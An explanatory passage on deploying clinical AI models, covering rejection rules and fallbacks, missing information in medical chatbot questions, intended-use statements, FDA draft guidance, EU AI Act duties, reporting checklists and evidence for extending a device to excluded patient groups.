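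The same calculation works on published risk–coverage results. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), withholding predictions on the most uncertain 5% of brain scans raised one model's accuracy on the rest from 96.2% to 98.0%. Per 1,000 scans, the model made about 38 errors, 19 of them on the 950 scans it kept. The other 19 were among the 50 it withheld predictions on, an error rate of 38%, which almost any radiologist would beat.

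The fallback's error rate has to be measured on the rejected patients, who may also be hard for people to assess. In the Korean study of eye photographs, specialists often missed the same borderline disease as the software. The type of error also matters, since a rejection rule can reduce total errors while increasing missed cases.

Developers usually take the fallback's error rate from doctors who worked without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether this is justified. In cases based on real patients with sudden breathing failure, 259 clinicians chose any combination of treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers hid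 all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the researchers marked for hiding.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, clinician told | 55% | 42% | 41% |

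Hiding the wrong predictions was better than showing them, but the clinicians still missed more treatments than they had without the model. Some may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers call this comparison exploratory.

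The experiment was online, and the cases without the model always came first. It also made the rejection rule look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no product can do. A simulation using the unassisted rate of 31% would have predicted 11 fewer missed treatments per 100 than the clinicians had.

### Fallback routes

The right fallback depends on which check the input failed, so the software should report the reason along with the rejection.

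| Failed check | Eye clinic | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Format and metadata | Export the file again or use a listed camera | Supply the missing field or unit |
| Quality | Take another photograph, with eye drops if allowed, then refer | Reattach the sensor and measure again |
| Similarity to the development data | A specialist reads the photograph, since a new one would be just as unfamiliar | A doctor reviews the patient |
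| The model's uncertainty | A specialist examines the eye | A doctor reviews the patient, and the model runs again after the next measurements |

On a ward, a blank next to a patient's name can look like a low score. The display should show that the patient has no score and why, and the ward should keep using its ordinary warning chart for that patient.

A referral helps only if the patient goes. In the Indian study, the health centre referred 64 people to an eye specialist. A month later, the researchers reached 28 of them by phone and found that nine had gone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. If most referred patients don't go, a rejected photograph can end with no examination at all, so retaking it is much more valuable than a referral. The study also reduced the number of photographs that had to be rejected. Poor lighting and power cuts had made 26% of images ungradable,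 and this fell to 4.4% after the team added a darkroom, better equipment and other changes.

Clinics should log every rejection with its reason and review the totals regularly. A sudden rise, like the jump from 31% to 84% in the thyroid study, often means something in the clinic has changed, such as a camera, a software setting or the mix of patients.

### Models that take free text

A chatbot that answers medical questions has almost no input specification. It accepts messages of any length, about any patient, with any detail missing. Suppose somebody writes, "I have diabetes and my sight has gone blurry. Should I worry?" The answer depends on whether the blurring developed over minutes or months, whether it affects one eye or both, and whether the person is pregnant, but no format check will detect that these details are missing.

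*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes missing facts from ambiguity. A careful reader can see the competing readings in an ambiguous question, but a question with missing facts can be clear and give no sign that anything is missing. In *MedClarify* (2026), removing key information from patient cases raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, and a system that asked follow-up questions cut the errors on incomplete cases by about 48%.

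Language models can ask such questions or decline to answer, but they do so unreliably. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took multiple-choice medical questions, deleted the details needed to answer them, and in some versions added an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that should include the correct one at least 90% of the time and is larger when the model is less certain. Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than deleting the details did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

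These tests included older models such as GPT-4.1, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two independent clinicians reviewed a sample of 50 responses. One judged 48% of them too confident for the information available, and the other judged 30% too confident. Four AI judges put the figure at 24% on average.

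The exact rates are uncertain because 14 of the 33 shortened messages in the sample were still answerable. Among responses to messages that had really lost clinical information, the clinicians' rates were slightly higher, at 54% and 32%, and the AI judges' rate was lower, at 21%. A developer who relies only on AI judges would probably underestimate the problem.

Models also differ in when they give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra these three options, with requests limited to one more fact. They tested the models on 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. In 137 of these, the models did not all choose the same action. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had 75% of the evidence, while Qwen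 asked for more in half of the cases where it already had all of it. When Qwen chose its own question instead of receiving a random fact, it was more likely to give a diagnosis afterwards, but not reliably more likely to be correct.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, likewise found that models often answer when they could abstain. A developer cannot correct this with one confidence threshold for all questions, because the reliability of a model's uncertainty varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question, as Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap*. A researcher at King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence scores to patients outside the models' tested scope as to textbook cases.

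Developers can therefore check inputs against a specification before they reach the model, instead of relying on the model to detect missing information. For the question about blurred sight, the product could require the person's age, how quickly the problem began, which eyes it affects and whether the person is pregnant. Fixed rules could then send people with sudden loss of sight straight to emergency care, and questions about children to a service that covers them. The model would answer only after the required fields were complete. These checks make the product slower and less flexible. They work best for a narrow service, because nobody can list the required fields for every possible medical question.

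To test whether a product detects missing information, developers can take complete cases, delete one required fact at a time and count how often the product answers anyway, as judged by clinicians. They should also run the complete cases, because a product that always asks for more information would score perfectly on the incomplete ones.

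## Stating who the model is for

An input specification covers what the software will accept. The maker must also state whom the product is for, and a regulator usually reviews that statement against the evidence. The statement has four main parts.

| Part | What it covers | Eye-screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the product does, who uses it and where | Clinic staff use it to decide which patients need an eye specialist |
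| Indications | The disease and the patients | Diabetic retinopathy in adults aged 18 to 80 with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier laser treatment |
| Contraindications | Situations in which a known risk outweighs the benefit | Pregnancy, because eye damage can worsen quickly between screenings |
| Limitations | Thin evidence and known weak points | The test set had almost no people with albinism |

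EU law combines the first two parts under the term "intended purpose", which depends on the manufacturer's advertisements as well as its instructions. A brochure that shows a 90-year-old having her eyes screened could therefore extend the intended purpose to patients of that age.

A patient group can be outside the indications without being contraindicated. The FDA's 1991 labelling advice reserves contraindications for known hazards. The developers of the eye model have no evidence on whether it works for people over 80. A doctor might reasonably use it for an 81-year-old who cannot travel to a specialist, but not for a pregnant woman.

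### Turning exclusions into a statement

Some of the exclusions in the eye-screening study translate easily into instructions, and others do not.

| Left out | Patients | What the maker can state |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the older camera | 1,900 | Use only with cameras A and B |
| Earlier laser treatment | 900 | Not for these patients |
| Retinal damage from another cause | 600 | Not for patients with a known diagnosis of this kind |
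| Over 80 | 600 | For ages 18 to 80 |
| No agreed diagnosis | 1,000 | The accuracy figures exclude photographs on which specialists disagreed |
| No HbA1c result | 400 | What the product does when the result is missing |
| Photographs too dark or blurred | 600 | The share of patients who get no answer |

Clinic staff can follow the instructions on cameras, laser treatment and age, which account for 3,400 of the 6,000 patients. They can only partly follow the instruction on other retinal damage, because many people with a blocked vein do not know they have it. No instruction could cover the disputed photographs, so the maker has to disclose that they were excluded next to the accuracy figures.

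The table also omits the 8,000 people without records. The maker cannot describe them in any indication, but can report which clinics supplied the data and what share of invited people attended.

### One authorised device, line by line

The stated use of IDx-DR, the retinopathy software from the German and American studies, closely matches the evidence for it. The table compares the FDA's 2018 authorisation with the supporting trial by Abràmoff and colleagues.

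| | Authorised for | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Adults, with no upper limit | People aged 22 to 84 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosed diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | The same |
| Symptoms | Not for people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters | People without symptoms |
| Earlier eye treatment | Not after laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye | The trial left these people out |
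| Pregnancy | Not for pregnant patients | No published results |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | The same |
| Users | Health care providers, including those outside eye care | Staff at ten primary care practices, after four hours of training |
| Blood sugar | Any level | Recruiters sought out extra people with poorly controlled diabetes |
| Cataracts | No restriction | 10% of the people analysed had a clouded or ungradable lens, but 48% of those who dropped out of the analysis did |

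Most lines match because the maker turned the trial's exclusions into instructions. The match is weakest for cataracts. The authorisation covers people with a clouded lens, but many of them were not included in the accuracy calculation, so a practice with many older patients should expect lower coverage than the trial reported. The one-sentence indication also does not mention eye drops, although some participants got a result only after being given them.

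The FDA's indication for Apple's ECG app matches the test results even more closely, because it covers detecting atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm only "on a classifiable waveform". The app's 98.3% sensitivity likewise excludes recordings it could not classify. However, a watch owner cannot know whether a recording is classifiable until after making it.

### What the FDA asks makers to provide

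The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what makers should submit before selling an AI-enabled device. The agency explains that "should" in the guidance means recommended, not required.

The FDA wants makers to explain how their test data represent the patients and equipment in the intended use, including the patients' age, sex, race, other illnesses, and severity and subtypes of disease. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Makers should provide a table that accounts for everyone they enrolled. They should also explain how they dealt with patients whose reference standard was missing or unclear, which would include the 1,000 people without an agreed diagnosis.

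Under the draft, makers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from the training data, but they should process test data only in ways that represent the data the model will receive in use. They should justify any exclusion or treatment of missing values in the test data by showing that the finished product does the same. For example, a maker could not delete glucose readings above 1,000 from the test set and then sell software that does not filter them out.

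For inputs, the label should state which devices and acquisition protocols are compatible, how staff must prepare the data, and what happens if an input is lost. The FDA also warns that fields with the same name can differ in meaning. One hospital may record sex at birth under "sex" and another may record the patient's own description, so the same code could give the model different information.

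As an example of a limitation, the FDA describes a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. That may not justify a formal warning, but a doctor would benefit from knowing it when the model predicts the rare form. The agency also notes that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and so narrow the population the manufacturer can claim it is for.

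The draft sets weaker requirements for small subgroups. A maker needs enough patients for a statistically sound result only if it claims something specific about a subgroup. Otherwise it should make an effort to include "reasonable numbers". The maker of a product for all adults could therefore test it on 12 people over 80 with retinopathy, detect the disease in 11 and report a sensitivity of 92%, although that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 62%.

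The recommended public summary would show the demographics of the training and test data beside those of the intended population. Its listed contents do not include the table accounting for everyone enrolled or the share of patients without a result. A buyer could therefore see that the ages and sexes match without learning how often the product gives no result.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

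Products that generate text raise a further problem, because a chatbot will answer questions about patients its maker never considered. The FDA (2026) asked for comments on such devices in August. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) lists intended-use boundaries among the questions behind that request. The FDA proposes to rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. That harm depends on the patient. Advice to wait a week before seeing a doctor about blurred vision may be harmless for someone who needs new glasses but disastrous for someone with a detached retina.

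### What public summaries contain

Readers can rarely make the kind of comparison shown for IDx-DR. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public documents of 691 devices that the FDA cleared from 1995 to 2023.

| Public documents reported | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Location of the study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
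| Demographic characteristics | 31 | 4.5% |

The FDA may have seen more than it published, so the audit measures what a hospital can find out rather than what the makers did. The new draft would address these gaps.

*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for 22.8% of devices, whose makers relied instead on similarity to an older product, known as the predicate. The FDA's main route to market, 510(k), allows this if the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one. These devices have no test population to report, so the claim about patients depends on the predicate. That may be reasonable when a maker changes the display of its own software, but two image-reading models with the same intended use can fail on different patients.

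### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides responsibility between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Three of its articles deal with patients and inputs.

| Article | Who | Duty | In the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Maker | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and identify gaps | Include enough people near 80 and photographs from both cameras |
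| 13 | Maker | Give instructions that state the intended purpose and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, accuracy for specific groups and input specifications | List the cameras and give results by age |
| 26 | Clinic or hospital | Follow the instructions and, where it controls the input data, ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative | Use a listed camera and screen only patients within the indications |

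Article 10, as published by activeMind.legal, also requires datasets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A maker could misread this as a reason to exclude every patient with a missing or odd value, which would make the data less representative. The qualification "in view of the intended purpose" should prevent that reading, because the clinic records a model is meant to work on will always contain errors.

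The same qualification creates a loophole. Data have to represent only the people the maker intends the system to be used on, so a maker who removes pregnant patients from the intended purpose no longer needs data on them. Article 13 limits the damage by requiring makers to describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks, such as screening a pregnant patient by mistake.

Article 26 is hard to apply to a single patient, because one photograph cannot be representative. In practice, a clinic's duty is to submit relevant inputs, such as the right view from the right camera. Representativeness matters more when a hospital retrains or adjusts a model on its own records.

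According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The earlier date also affects health care, because stand-alone systems include those that triage emergency patients. The amendment clarifies the grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a product already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline, so an eye-screening product sold in 2027 and left unchanged could remain exempt for years.

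In the meantime, the EU's medical device rules require instructions that specify indications, contraindications and patient groups, but they lack the AI Act's detailed provisions on datasets.

### Reporting and appraisal checklists

Most studies of clinical models never reach a regulator, so readers depend on what the researchers publish. TRIPOD+AI lists what to report in studies of prediction models, and STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging whether a prediction study's design is sound.

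| | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | State the criteria, the setting and the centres | State the criteria and whether the sample was consecutive, random or chosen for convenience | Judge whether the inclusions and exclusions were appropriate |
| Participant flow | Describe it, with the numbers who did and did not have the outcome | Show it in a diagram | Judge whether the analysis included everyone enrolled |
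| Unreadable or missing inputs | Explain how missing data were handled and how users should treat poor inputs | Explain how indeterminate results and missing data were handled | Judge whether the researchers handled missing data properly |

A study can follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still have a badly chosen cohort. Researchers who write "we excluded all photographs on which the graders disagreed" have met the requirement to report the exclusion. Users of PROBAST+AI must go further and decide whether that exclusion biased the result.

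Compliance was poor before the AI versions appeared. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) compared 152 studies with the original TRIPOD list. The median study reported 38.7% of the items. Although 98% of studies described the source of their data, only 3.9% fully reported the flow of participants, which shows who was left after exclusions.

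The scoring was strict, because an item with several parts counted only if a study reported all of them. The studies date from 2018 and 2019, so they do not show how well researchers follow TRIPOD+AI. Even with a complete flow diagram, a reader could not compare the cohort with the indications without the breakdown by patient characteristics that Equiflow adds.

### A review of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI-enabled device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed for device names together with outcomes such as death and readmission. They also looked for publications that cited the trial registration numbers in the devices' FDA summary pages.

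Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to registered trials. Of these, 12 had posted results, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis. Three of those nine covered race or ethnicity, and none covered language.

Almost all the trials left out children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials and 33% of the radiology trials left out pregnant women. Trials, especially in neurology, also often left out people who did not speak English and people with mental impairments.

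The percentages for pregnancy represent very few trials, only five of the review's 12 cardiovascular trials and one of its three radiology trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare the exclusions with each device's indications. Excluding children is correct if the device is only for adults, but it is a problem if the indications include children or if hospitals use the device on them anyway.

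The search probably missed some trials, because the review counted a registered trial only if the FDA's summary page led to it, and makers have little reason to add later trials to an old summary. The review lists no trial run solely in one country outside the United States, so it seems to have left out a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in more than 80,000 women, though its introduction cites that trial. The text describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the table classifies four as retrospective.

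The main finding holds despite these problems, because about three-quarters of the devices would still have no trials even if the search had missed nine of every ten. Its implications are less clear. An accuracy study can be enough to show that a screening product is useful if earlier treatment is already known to work, as it is for diabetic retinopathy, but the review would count such a study as a "surrogate" result. The review also has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI products have less evidence than other devices.

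### Use outside the stated population

Clinics will sometimes use a model on patients its maker excluded. Staff may forget to ask about pregnancy, or a hospital's record system may run the model automatically on everyone with a diabetes code.

Nobody is well placed to notice when the model is used on a patient it isn't meant for. The software can detect that a patient is 85 but not that she had laser treatment at another hospital. The maker may never see the patients' records. A patient whose disease is missed may lose her sight two years later, when a different doctor is treating her and has no reason to connect the loss with the screening. The FDA draft similarly notes that users of automated devices are less likely to detect a fall in performance.

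Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The draft also encourages them to monitor changes in patients and inputs, but the FDA does not generally require a monitoring plan for most 510(k) devices. A clinic can do some of this monitoring itself by logging each patient's age, camera, pregnancy status and earlier treatment. If 60 of 1,000 patients screened in a month were outside the indications, the clinic would know, long before any harm appeared, that its intake form was failing to exclude them.

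Responsibility for using a model outside its label depends on who decided to do so. In the United States, doctors may use a legally marketed device outside its label, although the maker may not promote such use. The doctor must then justify the decision under ordinary negligence rules. These rules assume that a doctor is exercising judgment, but IDx-DR gives its result without a doctor reading the photographs, so the only person who "decided" anything may be a receptionist who failed to ask a screening question. The hospital that designed the workflow would then seem to bear much of the responsibility, but courts have decided few cases of this kind.

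In the EU, an organisation that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's duties under the medical device rules. A hospital policy of screening every child with a product meant for adults is probably closer to such a change than one doctor's decision to use it for one child.

### Evidence for extending a claim

The evidence needed to add an excluded group depends on why the group might differ.

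People over 80 have the same disease as younger patients but more cataracts, so the developers need accuracy and coverage figures for them. Suppose they expect a sensitivity of 90% and want to measure it to within five percentage points. The usual formula gives the number of patients with the disease:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

If 10% of people over 80 need a specialist, the developers need about 1,390 readable sets of photographs. If the model can read only 80% of the sets, the developers have to photograph about 1,740 people. People whose photographs are unreadable also need a direct eye examination.

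Children may need a different threshold, as the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues found. The developers would choose it using one group of children and test it on another.

Screening during pregnancy needs a different kind of study, because an eye correctly judged healthy in the tenth week may not be healthy in the thirtieth. The developers would have to follow women through pregnancy to find out how often to repeat the screening.

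Some groups are too small for a model's maker to collect enough data on them. Albinism affects roughly one person in 20,000, so finding 30 people with both albinism and diabetes would take records on about 600,000 adults with diabetes. For such groups, the maker should keep stating the limitation indefinitely.

Such an extension would usually need a new submission to the regulator. The developers can collect much of the evidence beforehand by running the model silently on excluded patients, who still receive their normal care. This exposes nobody to a wrong answer and shows how often the model's quality check would reject these patients' photographs.

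### The cost of excluding and of including

Strict exclusions can deny people a useful product. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also expects generative AI to expand care in underserved communities. The Chamber represents device makers, who gain from faster authorisation, and its letter does not deal with particular patient groups. But its point about access also applies to groups that trials leave out, such as pregnant women and people who do not speak the local language, because they may also have the hardest time getting to a specialist.

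Abulibdeh and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. A device that nobody tested in pregnant women may still be used in an obstetric emergency, where a wrong answer could be very harmful.

The two arguments concern different decisions. Testing the model on more patients addresses both, because it produces evidence without requiring anyone to rely on the model. Deciding what to do for a group before that evidence exists is harder, and depends largely on what the excluded patients would get instead.

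Suppose a region has 1,000 people over 80 with diabetes, 100 of whom need treatment. Its specialists can examine only 400 of them a year, but would identify everyone they see who needs treatment. If they choose patients at random, they will find 40 of the 100. A model that flags 60% of the people who need treatment and 30% of the others would send them 330 patients, including 60 who need treatment. Its sensitivity is poor, but 20 more people would get treatment. But if the specialists could examine all 1,000, using the model would mean missing 40 people they would otherwise have found.

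A region with too few specialists could also use the untested model only to decide who is seen first. The specialists would examine the 330 flagged patients, then use their other 70 appointments for people the model had cleared, which would find about four more cases. As long as the model flags diseased people more often than healthy ones, this does better than seeing patients in random order, even if the model's sensitivity is unknown. This use requires that nobody leave the waiting list because of a clear result, which is hard to guarantee because a patient who hears that the software found nothing may not come back, and a busy clinic may not call.
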